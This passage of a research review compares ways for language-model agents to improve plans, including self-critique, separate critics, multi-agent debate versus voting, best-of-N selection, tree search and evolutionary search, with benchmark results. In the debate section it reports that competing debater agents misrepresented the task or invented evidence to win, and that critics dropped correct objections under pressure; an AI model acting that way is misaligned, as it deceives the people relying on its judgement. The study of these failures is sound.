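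Accuracy with self-critique was within a few points of accuracy with the perfect verifier on the small Blocksworld problems and the easier Logistics ones. On Blocksworld problems with up to seven blocks, the gap was 13 points. Most of the critic's remaining errors were wrong plans it accepted. On the harder Logistics problems, accuracy stayed below 40% even with a perfect verifier, so the main limit there was the model's ability to write a valid plan.

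All the models date from October 2024. On the small Blocksworld problems, a single self-critique, with no example critiques provided, raised GPT-4o's score from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2, a smaller open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld, so a model evidently has to be fairly capable before it can check its own plans.

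The loop used more compute than the baseline, so some of the gain could come from having more attempts. For 1,000 Blocksworld problems, the loop made about 6,100 model calls with single critiques and 14,000 with five votes, while the baseline made one call per problem.

### Written rules and a procedure for applying them

Bohnet and colleagues wrote the rules into the critic's prompt, which may explain part of the difference between these findings. A critic with a list of preconditions can look up whether a step is allowed, while a model reviewing its answer to a mathematics problem has no such list. The rules cannot fully explain the difference, however, because Valmeekam and colleagues also gave their critic a description of the domain.

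Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critic's instructions one after another and ran the loop on 1,000 Blocksworld problems each time. About 56% of the first drafts were right in every run.

| Critic's instructions | Accuracy after the loop |
|---|---|
| Rules, three-step procedure and an order to verify every action | 79.5% |
| Without the rules | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-step procedure | 64.0% |
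| Also without the order to verify every action | 57.5% |

Removing the rules lowered the score by 5 points, and removing the instructions for applying them lowered it by another 17. The rules may matter more than this suggests, because Blocksworld is a standard textbook example and the model probably knew its rules already. An unfamiliar domain would be a better test. The last row also shows that the chance to redraft helps little by itself, since the model could still redraft up to ten times but hardly improved when given only a vague request to evaluate the plan.

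Prompt wording mattered even with the same model. Bohnet and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with prompts from the earlier studies, translated into the formal language that planning programs use. Self-critique raised the model's accuracy from 40.3% to 47.3%. When they also asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 65.0%.

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both groups found that self-critique helps in Blocksworld, but it helped far more when the critic was given written rules and had to apply them to one action at a time, recording the state after each. The critic then answers a series of small questions, such as whether anything is on top of b2, instead of judging the whole plan at once. VAL does the same checks automatically, whereas the critic occasionally makes mistakes.

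### Results with newer models

Self-critique also worked best in a 2026 study when the model could check its answer against explicit conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested one round of self-critique on five models. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, which require finding true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. Solutions are hard to find, but the model can check one by going through the list. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. Self-critique changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13.25% on the reasoning and knowledge questions.

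Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse after self-critique in Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. There are many reasonable clues and no single correct one. The model changed its clue in about 99% of turns, so it seems to have treated the request for a review as a request for a different clue.

A model that is usually right also has more to lose. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for a single round of revision. If a is the accuracy before revision, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then:

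Change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.5% on school mathematics before revising its own answers. It corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its score by 6.5 points. At the same two rates, a model that started at 95% would lose 1.6 points. This helps explain why GPT-4, which started at 95.5%, lost accuracy in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks and found that always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark.

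Reasoning models also do much of this checking before they give an answer. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the two reasoning families, gained almost nothing from a separate round of self-verification.

Such models now solve many planning problems without a critique loop. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four sets of problems, including a version of Mystery Blocksworld. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used far harder problems, with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. The gains that Bohnet and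 colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence of how much a critique loop would help a current model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared prompting strategies, including self-refinement, and found no clear gain from the more elaborate ones.

A model that reasons for longer risks abandoning a valid plan. *SafeInferCom* (2026) tracked the plans that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model considered while it worked on a set of lift-scheduling problems. In 84.4% of its failures, the model had reached a valid plan and then replaced it with a wrong one. A verifier that checked plans as they appeared could have stopped the model before it discarded the valid plan.

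### Requests without written rules

Unlike a Blocksworld problem, a request to fix a bug or build an app doesn't come with complete rules and an exact goal. The agent can find some rules in its environment, such as which functions exist and what arguments they take, and a critic can check the plan against those. But the critic usually has only the agent's own specification to judge what counts as success.

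A critic that checks which imports each edit affects will reject an edit to the CSV branch if the OpenRefine specification includes the CSV import requirement, but will approve it if the requirement is missing, even though it checks just as carefully.

Huang and colleagues show that self-critique can appear to improve results by making up for an unclear first prompt. In an earlier study, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that the model had to use all of them, but the critique prompt had it identify any missing words. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, self-critique raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement in the first prompt, the model used 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and self-critique lowered that to 75.1%.

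An agent that knows what its critic will check should therefore include those checks in the specification before drafting. *SIMMER* (2026) supports this for planning. The model works through a set list of checks before it writes a plan, instead of criticising the plan afterwards. Over 100 tasks, this reduced GPT-5.4's failures by about 1.5 per task on average compared with ordinary prompting, including some failures whose effects appear only later in the plan. This comparison doesn't show that checking first works better than self-critique.

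Written requirements don't settle every doubt. Jin and colleagues had more success when they turned such a doubt into something the model could observe. In their method, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differ, it identifies a visible detail that would show which is right, then looks for that detail with both answers hidden. In a preliminary test, the method caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

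A coding agent can often get much more conclusive evidence by trying the planned edit in a throwaway copy of the project. The result gives the critic information the model did not have when it wrote the plan.

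## Review by a separate critic and debate among agents

A model that criticises its own plan tends to repeat its own mistakes. Adversarial review and debate bring in other agents, which takes more model calls than self-critique. The extra calls are worthwhile only if the other agents find problems that the first model missed.

### How adversarial review works

Eisele, in *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Clear Specs*, recommends that one agent draft a specification and a different one attack it before any coding starts. The procedure goes roughly like this:

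1. The reviewer receives the user's request, the draft specification and the evidence behind it, such as code and test results. It doesn't receive the author's conversation.
2. It searches for faults. Eisele's prompt asks for contradictions, ambiguous terms, hidden dependencies, claims that nobody can test and missing failure cases. It also asks for ways to pass the written criteria "while still violating the intent".
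3. It returns a list of objections, each with a concrete case in which the fault would cause trouble.
4. The author either changes the specification or rejects the objection and gives evidence.
5. If the specification has changed, the reviewer looks at it again, until it has no more objections or the budget runs out.

Suppose the draft for the OpenRefine bug says only that TSV cells must keep their spaces when trimming is off. A reviewer could object that a patch that never strips spaces from any file would meet this requirement. The author can then open the code, see that one class handles both TSV and CSV, and add the missing requirements about CSV import and the trimming option.

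If the reviewer also objects to OpenRefine's two definitions of whitespace, the author should reject the objection as outside the request. An author that had to accept every objection would write a much larger specification than the user wanted.

### Fresh contexts, different models and verifiers

The author's conversation contains the reasoning behind the draft, including any wrong early assumption. A reviewer without that conversation has to find support for each requirement in the documents. The benchmark *E2E-SWE* (2026) uses this idea to check its tasks. One reviewing agent sees a task's specification and hidden tests but not the reference program, and flags any test that depends on a choice the specification leaves open. A reviewer that had seen the program could take the missing choice from it without noticing.

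A fresh context doesn't change the model, though, so a new copy may well misread the request in the same way.

A different model is less likely to share the mistake. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had six models look for errors in GPT-4's answers. They then paired the models and calculated that a judge who always sided with whichever one was right would remove 18% to 77% of the mistakes the better model made alone, depending on the pair. The reduction tended to be larger for models from different companies. Real judges don't know which model is right, so these figures are upper limits. *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026) describes a small practical example in which Codex reviewed Claude Code's finished code and exposed assumptions that nobody had examined during the work.

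A verifier adds evidence that doesn't depend on any model's judgement. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them dedicated adversarial reviewers, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single test showed that the flaw didn't exist. If an objection to a plan concerns something the agent can test, such as whether Univocity strips spaces by default, one trial import is better evidence than another round of opinions.

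### How well agents review real specifications

*SLR-Eval* (2026) tests this directly. Its 58 tasks come from design proposals for seven open-source projects, including Linux, Python and Kubernetes (a system for running programs across many computers). An agent receives the first draft of a proposal, the project's code at that date and earlier proposals. It then lists the draft's deficiencies and suggests revisions. Three language models compare these lists with 1,726 points taken from later discussions among each project's own experts.

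In one task, the draft specification was meant to stop large jobs from blocking each other. If two jobs need four processors each and the cluster has only four, each job can take two and wait forever for the rest. The draft still assigned processors one at a time and let jobs keep them while waiting for more, so an agent could implement it perfectly and the jobs could still deadlock.

The best of 23 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum reasoning setting, scored 0.447 out of 1. Of the experts' points, 35.6% were not caught by any agent. Omissions made up 58% of the deficiencies, and agents did worst on these, finding 22.8% of them on average. Checking the sentences in a document is evidently easier than noticing what is missing.

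The results varied a lot by subject. Opus 5.5 found 65.0% of the problems with backward compatibility and later changes, the kind that the CSV requirement guards against. On questions of scope and rationale, all agents averaged only 11.1%.

Agents were also worse at fixing a specification than at finding its flaws. When they correctly identified a flaw, their revisions met only 47% of the experts' criteria for fixing it. An author should therefore judge an objection separately from the proposed fix.

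Under this scoring, an agent gets no credit for a good objection that the experts never raised, and it loses points for a bad one only if the objection contradicts something the experts decided. The benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how many false alarms an author would have to deal with. It also doesn't include building the software, so it can't show whether the review would have improved the result.

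### Reviewing the reviewer

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) adds a second agent that criticises the review. The main agent writes code or a plan, then leaves it unchanged while the reviewer and the critic argue about the review for up to five rounds. Once they agree, the main agent makes the changes, and the process repeats until the reviewer and critic immediately agree that there is nothing to fix.

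They compared this with simpler methods on 105 programming problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. The agents reviewed code here, not plans.

| Method | All problems solved | Hard problems solved (of 57) | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 | 1 |
| Self-critique | 77% | 35 | 1 |
| One reviewer | 77% | 36 | 2 |
| Two independent reviewers | 75% | 34 | 3 |
| Three reviewers and one agent that combines their reports | 82% | 39 | 5 |
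| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 43 | 3 |

A single reviewer with a fresh context produced no measurable improvement. With a reviewer and a critic together, about ten more problems were solved than with no review, which is encouraging, but the test was small.

On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code resolved 75.2% of 500 tasks with the reviewer and critic and 71.6% without them. It resolved 18 more tasks but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. The experiment had no compute-matched baseline, and since the agents could review both plans and code, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from reviewing plans.

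One failure did begin during planning, on a task to add a single option to a function that writes tables. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the matching read function separately, and the critic did not dismiss the question as out of scope. The main agent added code to handle that case, and the patch failed the tests. Without review, the agent had solved the task with a smaller patch. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks scope.

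Conversely, the critic may give in too easily. In a separate test of review quality, a critic pointed out a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic backed down. Qiu and Gill call this *false consensus*. They changed the rules so that a critic who disagrees must either cite code that contradicts the reviewer or state that it has only a concern. If it has only a concern, the reviewer must find code that settles the matter.

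The new rules raised the score for matching human reviewers' comments from 0.457 to 0.533, where 1 is perfect. A single reviewer scored 0.495, so debate between agents had made reviews worse until the rules required evidence. The researchers wrote the rules after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

### Critics that review plans

Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent for Jules, the company's coding agent. The second agent critiques and refines every plan that will go ahead without a person's approval, before Jules runs any code. Google reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates but does not explain in the announcement how the critic works or how the reduction was measured. The figure could be relative or in percentage points, so a failure rate of 40% would fall to either about 36% or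 30.5%.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests two kinds of task. In one, a model writes a complete plan before acting. In the other, it sees the record of a task in progress and chooses what to do next. The study compares self-critique with a separate critic, each with and without a list of six common kinds of error: misunderstanding the goal, leaving work undone, breaking a constraint, faulty logic, misusing a tool and inventing facts.

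These are the averages for the six open-weight models in the experiment:

| Method | Complete plans correct | Next steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 22.9% | 71.2% |
| Self-critique | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Separate critic | 37.7% | 74.9% |
| Self-critique with the error list | 44.6% | 66.2% |
| Separate critic with the error list | 53.7% | 75.9% |

For complete plans, a separate critic outperformed self-critique by 9 to 11 percentage points. The error list improved results more, by 16 to 18 points. This fits the earlier finding that self-critique in Blocksworld improved when the critic had a procedure to follow. Some of the benefit may be specific to the benchmark, since the model that graded the plans used the same six categories.

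When agents were choosing their next step, self-critique made the average result worse, while a separate critic made it slightly better. Most of these choices were already right, so a model that reconsidered them had more chances to introduce errors than to fix them.

Sun and colleagues also carried out the plans on 200 tasks from each of two benchmarks in which agents work with simulated tools and users. They compared each model's original plan with the version it wrote after one critique. On ToolSandbox, which measures how closely an agent's actions follow a reference, the revised plans scored 3.4 to 5.5 points higher out of 100. On τ²-bench, which gives a reward of up to 1 for completing a task, they scored 0.03 to 0.07 higher.

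The plans improved far more than the results. On τ²-bench, the share of GPT-4o's plans that were correct rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, but its average reward rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. Without a plan, its reward was 0.54.

Even these gains may overstate how much a critic usually helps. The critic was Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model than the three it advised. The researchers also told it not to leak the answer and kept information about the correct outcome from the planning model, which suggests that the critic had some of this information. An ordinary reviewer would not.

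### How a debate works

Du and colleagues introduced the standard form of debate between language models in 2023. It goes like this:

1. Several agents, usually copies of one model, answer the same question independently.
2. Each agent receives its own answer and the others' answers, along with their reasoning. The prompt tells it to treat the other opinions as advice and revise its answer.
3. All the agents revise at the same time, then read one another's new answers and revise again, for a fixed number of rounds.
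4. The most common answer in the last round wins.

In some debates, each agent sees only some of the other agents' answers. In others, a central agent collects the answers and writes a new one. A debate may also assign the agents opposite sides and have a judge choose the winner.

The last step is a vote, which a program could instead hold right after step 1. Any gain over a single agent could therefore come from the vote rather than the revisions. With five agents and two rounds of revision, a debate takes 15 model calls, while a vote on the first answers takes five.

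### Debate compared with voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects. They ran five agents on seven sets of questions covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences. The average accuracy was:

| Model | One agent | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
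| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

Voting did best with both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. With Qwen, all of voting's advantage came from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six question sets, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate and a plain vote scored within a point of each other on all four question sets. These results suggest that debate usually did no better than a vote that used a third as much computation.

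Marking errors may explain some of debate's earlier reputation. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers with the older method, debate scored 75.3% on school mathematics, compared with 67.0% for voting. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored higher, with 94.0% to debate's 88.7%.

They also proved a theorem that could explain these results. An agent's belief is like a jar of ten balls, each marked with an answer. If six carry the right answer, the agent is right 60% of the time. In a round of debate, the agent sees five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. If the agents are all equally good, three of those five answers will be right on average. The jar then holds 15 balls, of which nine are right on average, which is still 60%.

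In general, if the jar holds S balls, a share p of them are right, and the agent sees n answers, then:

Expected share after the round = (Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

Some debates will drift towards the right answer and others away from it, but the average stays where it started. Mathematicians call this a *martingale*. The agents' measured accuracy stayed nearly flat over five rounds on most sets of questions, though Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

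A majority vote can still be more accurate than the average agent, because independent mistakes partly cancel out. If five agents each pick the right one of two answers 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If a debate then persuades everyone to join the majority, the final vote is still right 68% of the time, so the extra calls don't improve accuracy.

Voting works only if the right answer is the one the model gives most often. Suppose a model wrongly reads the OpenRefine report as covering all imports 60% of the time. Five copies voting independently would choose that reading 68% of the time. Debate among identical copies would not fix this unless one of them had a reason that could change the others' answers.

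### When disagreement adds information

The theorem assumes that agents count answers, giving each the same weight, and ignore the arguments for them. It also assumes that an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it hears from, as it would if identical agents all read one another's answers.

Suppose four agents plan to change both branches of the OpenRefine importer, and a fifth objects, quoting a passing test for CSV and pointing out that the report mentions only TSV. A majority vote would reject the fifth agent's answer, but that answer should count for more than one vote because the other agents can check the report and the test, and both support it.

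Several papers include this in their mathematical models. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected accuracy rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private judgement that each agent makes after reading the others' responses. If training makes that judgement favour the truth, debate improves the agents' beliefs on average. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the theorem with one by Hu and colleagues, who proved that debate can beat voting under certain conditions. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents learn from one another.

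Whether real agents can tell a good argument from a bad one seems to depend on the model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B gained little from debate compared with voting, while the newer Qwen3-4B gained consistently under the same rules.

To estimate how much debate could improve, Choi and colleagues ran a version of their experiment that used the answer key to make any agent that gave the right answer keep it for the remaining rounds. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% from voting. Correct answers evidently appear during debates and then get lost or outvoted. Real systems have no answer key, but they could protect some correct answers with tests, or with quotations that a program can check against the source.

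### Pressure to agree

Agents often give up a correct answer because the others disagree. When Chen, Niu and colleagues told pairs of agents to reach a consensus about whether a text contained an error, the pair's score was close to the average of the two agents' separate scores. If one agent was much stronger, it tended to abandon its correct judgement. The pair therefore beat its better member only when the two were about equally good.

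Agents did worse when told to compete. Each debater defended an assigned side before a judge, and some misrepresented the task or invented evidence to win. For four of the six pairs of models, accuracy on a measure that rewards finding every error was 14 to 45 points lower than when the stronger agent worked alone.

Chen and colleagues got better results by asking each agent to supply evidence the other had missed and to concede correct points. A program also checked that their quotations matched the source exactly. Of the three kinds of debate, only this one beat the stronger single agent on average. Like the rules Qiu and Gill wrote for their critic, it makes agents base their arguments on something the other side can check.

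An agent that adopts the majority's answer may not have discarded its own. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined this with questions that depend on an intermediate fact, such as which country the Sagrada Família is in. Scripted agents unanimously gave a wrong answer, and the researchers examined the internal activity of the models that adopted it. In three of the four models, the original fact was still represented alongside the one behind the majority's answer. Agreement at the end of a debate can therefore be weaker evidence than it looks.

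Agents can also fail to agree because each is too willing to adopt the other's view. Gu, Wang and colleagues, in *Analyze–Compose–Execute*, saw some agents swap answers back and forth indefinitely. In their method, an observer lists where the debaters differ, and each debater can then keep its answer, rethink it alone or borrow from the other. With GPT-3.5, this averaged 61.0% on 23 sets of hard reasoning questions, against 50.2% for Du and colleagues' method. Gu, Wang and colleagues compared their method only with other kinds of debate, so the result doesn't show that it would beat a vote.

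### Debates about plans

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers that a program can count. But five agents will hardly ever write the same plan, and several plans may be good. Disagreements about plans may also be more informative, because agents that have explored different parts of a project know different things.

The best test so far is by Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Debate*. Their system debates how to fix a bug before an agent edits any code:

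1. A program maps the project's code, recording which functions call which and how classes depend on one another.
2. Starting from names in the bug report, the system follows these links to build up to 20 chains of code through which the fault might have spread. It keeps the longest chain and the five that differ most from it and from each other.
3. Several agents rank the six chains and vote for the most promising one.
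4. Five agents each write a plan based on that chain, stating what to change, where and why.
5. Each agent reads the other plans, criticises them, and defends and revises its own.
6. Another agent turns the revised plans into a single plan, which guides the agent that edits the code.

One example is a bug in Django that stopped developers from replacing a built-in display method with their own. An agent working alone went straight to that method's code. In the debate, another agent argued that the fault was in the step that registers a field, where Django overwrote the developer's method without checking whether it existed. The right fix was to add that check. The second agent contributed a fact about a different part of the code, and the jar of balls leaves out this kind of disagreement.

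With the model DeepSeek-V3, SWE-Debate resolved 41.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two ordinary coding agents using the same model each resolved 38.8%. Li and colleagues also removed parts of their system one at a time:

| Version | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 41.4% |
| Without debate | 37.2% |
| Without the plan | 35.4% |
| Without multiple chains | 31.4% |

Debate accounted for 4.2 points, or 21 tasks, but the choice of chains mattered more. With only one chain to consider, the system did worse than with no plan, perhaps because a detailed plan for the wrong part of the code is worse than letting the agent explore on its own.

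Li and colleagues did not test whether a vote would have done as well as the debate, for example by having the five agents write plans independently and asking a judge to choose one. The version without debate made fewer model calls, so some of the 4.2-point difference may come from the extra calls. All five agents ran on the same model with different prompts, which probably limited how much they disagreed.

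In *AgriAgent* (2026), which plans agricultural tasks, several supervising agents write plans, then critique, defend and revise them in rounds before the system picks or merges the plans. In *Adaptive Confidence Gating in Multi-Agent Collaboration for Efficient and Optimized Code Generation* (2026), agents with different priorities debate a plan for a program, and another agent resolves the remaining contradictions before coding begins.

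Even less evidence supports debates about specifications. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies to Enhance Requirements Engineering with Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the roles that agents can play, such as debater, critic, summariser and judge, but the classification can't show which roles lead to better requirements. A useful experiment would give several agents the same short request and compare three ways to settle disagreements: a vote on each disputed requirement, a debate, and a debate in which every claim needs a quotation or a test result. For OpenRefine, the agents would vote on or debate whether CSV import should change, and the researchers could then test the finished patch on a CSV file.

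## Generating several plans and combining them

If five agents write five plans for the OpenRefine bug, the system still needs a single plan. The simplest approach is to choose the best of the five. A more ambitious system builds plans step by step, compares them while they are unfinished and drops the weak ones. The most ambitious approach, recombination, writes a new plan from parts of the old ones. Suppose one plan keeps both leading and trailing spaces but ignores the trimming option, while another respects the option but forgets trailing spaces. Neither plan is correct, but combining the first plan's handling of spaces with the second's handling of the option gives the right fix.

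### Choosing one of several plans

In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes N candidate plans and the system keeps the one that a verifier or a model scores highest. *Explore-Execute Chain* (2025) includes a typical selection prompt, in which a model gets a numbered list of plans and instructions to weigh their logic, likely success and efficiency, then return the best one unchanged.

Another option is to carry out every plan and compare the results. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2025), in *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Path Plan Aggregation*, did this with mathematics and science questions. They first had the model attempt each problem repeatedly without plans. With more attempts, the model solved more problems at least once, but majority voting hardly improved results on a set of hard science questions. The extra attempts produced correct answers that did not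 win the vote.

They then trained a planner to write several short plans and a selector to score the finished solutions. With three solutions per question, the model Qwen2.5-7B averaged the following across five sets of questions:

| How the model produced three solutions | Accuracy with the trained selector |
|---|---|
| Without a plan | 49.4% |
| One plan, carried out three times | 54.2% |
| Three plans written separately | 54.2% |
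| Three plans written together | 58.4% |

Three plans written separately did no better than one plan used three times. Plans written together did better, probably because the model could make each one differ from the earlier ones, although the researchers had also trained the planner to work this way. The selector mattered even more, as the plans written together scored only 47.8% when a majority vote replaced it.

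Many agents can't test every plan before choosing one. A coding agent can try five patches in throwaway copies of a project, but an agent that sends emails can't send five versions and keep the best. It has to choose by reading the plans, which makes scoring errors more likely.

### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

A plan's score combines its true quality with some scoring error. Choosing the highest-scoring plan therefore favours both good plans and plans that happen to be overrated.

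Suppose that quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions. Measure everything in standard deviations of true quality, and let e be the standard deviation of the error. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + e²). The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen plan appears to be 1.42 × √(1 + e²) above average. Only a share 1/(1 + e²) of that lead reflects quality, which gives:

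True quality of the chosen plan = 1.42 / √(1 + e²)

If quality and error have equal spread, e is 1. The chosen plan then looks about 2.0 standard deviations better than average but is really about 1.0 better. The same calculation for 64 candidates, where the constant is 2.34 instead of 1.42, shows what a larger pool achieves:

| Spread of scoring error (e) | Apparent quality, 8 plans | True quality, 8 plans | Apparent quality, 64 plans | True quality, 64 plans |
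|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 0.45 | 7.41 | 0.74 |

With the poorest scorer, going from 8 plans to 64 raises the chosen plan's apparent quality by 2.9 but its true quality by only 0.3, so the score overstates the plan's quality by much more than before. Real scoring errors can be worse than those in this model. If the scorer gives very high scores to a few bad plans, a larger pool is more likely to contain one, and adding candidates can lower the true quality of the chosen plan.

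Averaging several scorers reduces the problem if their errors are independent. With eight plans and e = 1, averaging three such scorers would raise the true quality of the chosen plan from 1.01 to 1.23. In practice the errors overlap, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the scorers make. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) combined the scores of three versions of a model that predicts a plan's results. The combination chose better than a single version in 12 of 18 set-ups, but the median gain was only 1.6% of the distance to perfect selection.

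### Searching a tree of partial plans

Ten stages with three options each give 59,049 complete plans, far too many to write out. A tree search instead scores partial plans and extends the promising ones.

*Tree of Thoughts* is the best-known version for language models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested it among other prompting strategies. They prompt the model for exactly three candidates for the next one to three actions, then use a separate prompt to have it score each candidate from 0 to 10 for validity and progress towards the goal. The search then continues from the chosen candidates. A wrong score early on may cause the search to drop the only branch that leads to the goal.

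*Monte Carlo tree search* is more cautious because it can return to a branch that did badly at first. At each fork, it follows the branch with the highest value of:

v/c + C × √(ln(p)/c)

Here v is the branch's total reward so far, c is how many times the search has visited it, p is how many times the search has visited the fork, and C is a constant. The first term favours branches with a high average reward, and the second favours branches the search has seldom tried. Suppose C is 1.5 and the search has reached a fork 20 times. A branch with 15 visits and an average reward of 0.8 scores 1.47, while one with 5 visits and an average of 0.6 scores 1.76, so the search tries the second branch next, despite its lower average.

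*SPIRAL* (Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues) gives a language model three jobs in this search. As the *planner*, the model proposes the next action. As the *simulator*, it predicts what the action would return, so the agent doesn't have to use the real tool. As the *critic*, it scores the action's strategic merit. The reward is half this score and half a basic validity check, and the program adds it to every earlier step on the branch. The search runs for 50 rounds.

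They tested SPIRAL on tasks that require a sequence of calls to everyday services. The comparison is with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, either once or five times with a vote:

| Model | One attempt | Five attempts and a vote | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 66.6% | 68.8% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.9% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.0% | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| Phi 4 | 85.7% | 86.5% | 91.6% |
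| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.7% | 89.5% | 97.7% |

SPIRAL made more model calls and took longer than the five-attempt baseline, but it used fewer tokens, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the gain.

The comparison with other tree searches is less direct because Zhang and colleagues ran each method only on tasks where a single ordinary attempt had failed. An agent in use could not know which attempts had failed. With Llama 4, the final accuracy was 83.6% for SPIRAL, 67.4% for an earlier Monte Carlo method called LATS and about 61% for Tree of Thoughts.

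More searching did not help when the scores were uninformative. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with Llama 3.3 scored 87.6% after 15 rounds and 86.3% after 50. Widening and deepening Tree of Thoughts also made no difference. On a second set of tasks, choosing AI models from a catalogue, SPIRAL with Llama 3.3 scored 97.4%. Giving every action the same reward reduced this to 89.1%, and removing the simulator reduced it to 69.5%. The simulator mattered less for the everyday services, where removing it lowered Llama 4's score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The simulator's value presumably depends on how well a model can predict what a tool will return.

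### Drawing branches from different models

A tree search can also fail because all its branches are alike. *SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) has several different models take turns proposing the next step. The program chooses which model to use with a formula like the one above, favouring models that have done well and models it has seldom used. After a failed attempt, one model writes a note on what went wrong, which all the models receive.

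The search generates four branches at a time. On a set of programming problems, all four were different from each other less than 20% of the time with one small model and more than 80% of the time with three, and accuracy also rose. Changing the prompts or increasing the randomness of one model's output had little effect, so using different models seems to add more variety than sampling one model repeatedly.

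With three large models, SYMPHONY answered 79% of questions in HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. LATS had scored 71% and another multi-agent search 76%. In a simulated online shop, SYMPHONY met all the customer's requirements 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the best earlier search.

These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of mixing models. The earlier scores come from another paper and were obtained with GPT-4 alone, whereas SYMPHONY combined GPT-4 with newer models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. On HotpotQA, the test program also reported immediately whether each answer was right, so the search had a perfect verifier. The measurements of variety are more convincing because Zhu and colleagues made them within a single system.

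### Evolving plans with a programmed score

Choosing among finished plans can't produce anything better than the best candidate. An evolutionary search can, because it writes new plans from the strongest parts of earlier ones. Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, introduced a method of this kind called Mind Evolution:

1. *Create a population.* The model writes five plans independently and revises each one three times, which gives 20 candidates.
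2. *Score them.* A program checks each plan against the task's constraints, gives it a score and lists its faults in words.
3. *Select parents.* The system draws up to five plans at random, with better odds for higher scores. Weaker plans keep a small chance because they may contain a useful part.
4. *Recombine.* The model reads the parents and their faults. It first plays a critic who analyses them and suggests repairs, then an author who writes one new plan. It revises this plan three times, with new feedback each time.
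5. *Repeat.* The new plans join the population, and the process runs for up to ten generations.

To preserve variety, the system evolves four separate populations of plans, called islands. It copies the best plans from each island to the next, and every three generations it replaces the plans on the two weakest islands with strong ones from elsewhere. It is limited to 800 candidate plans per task.

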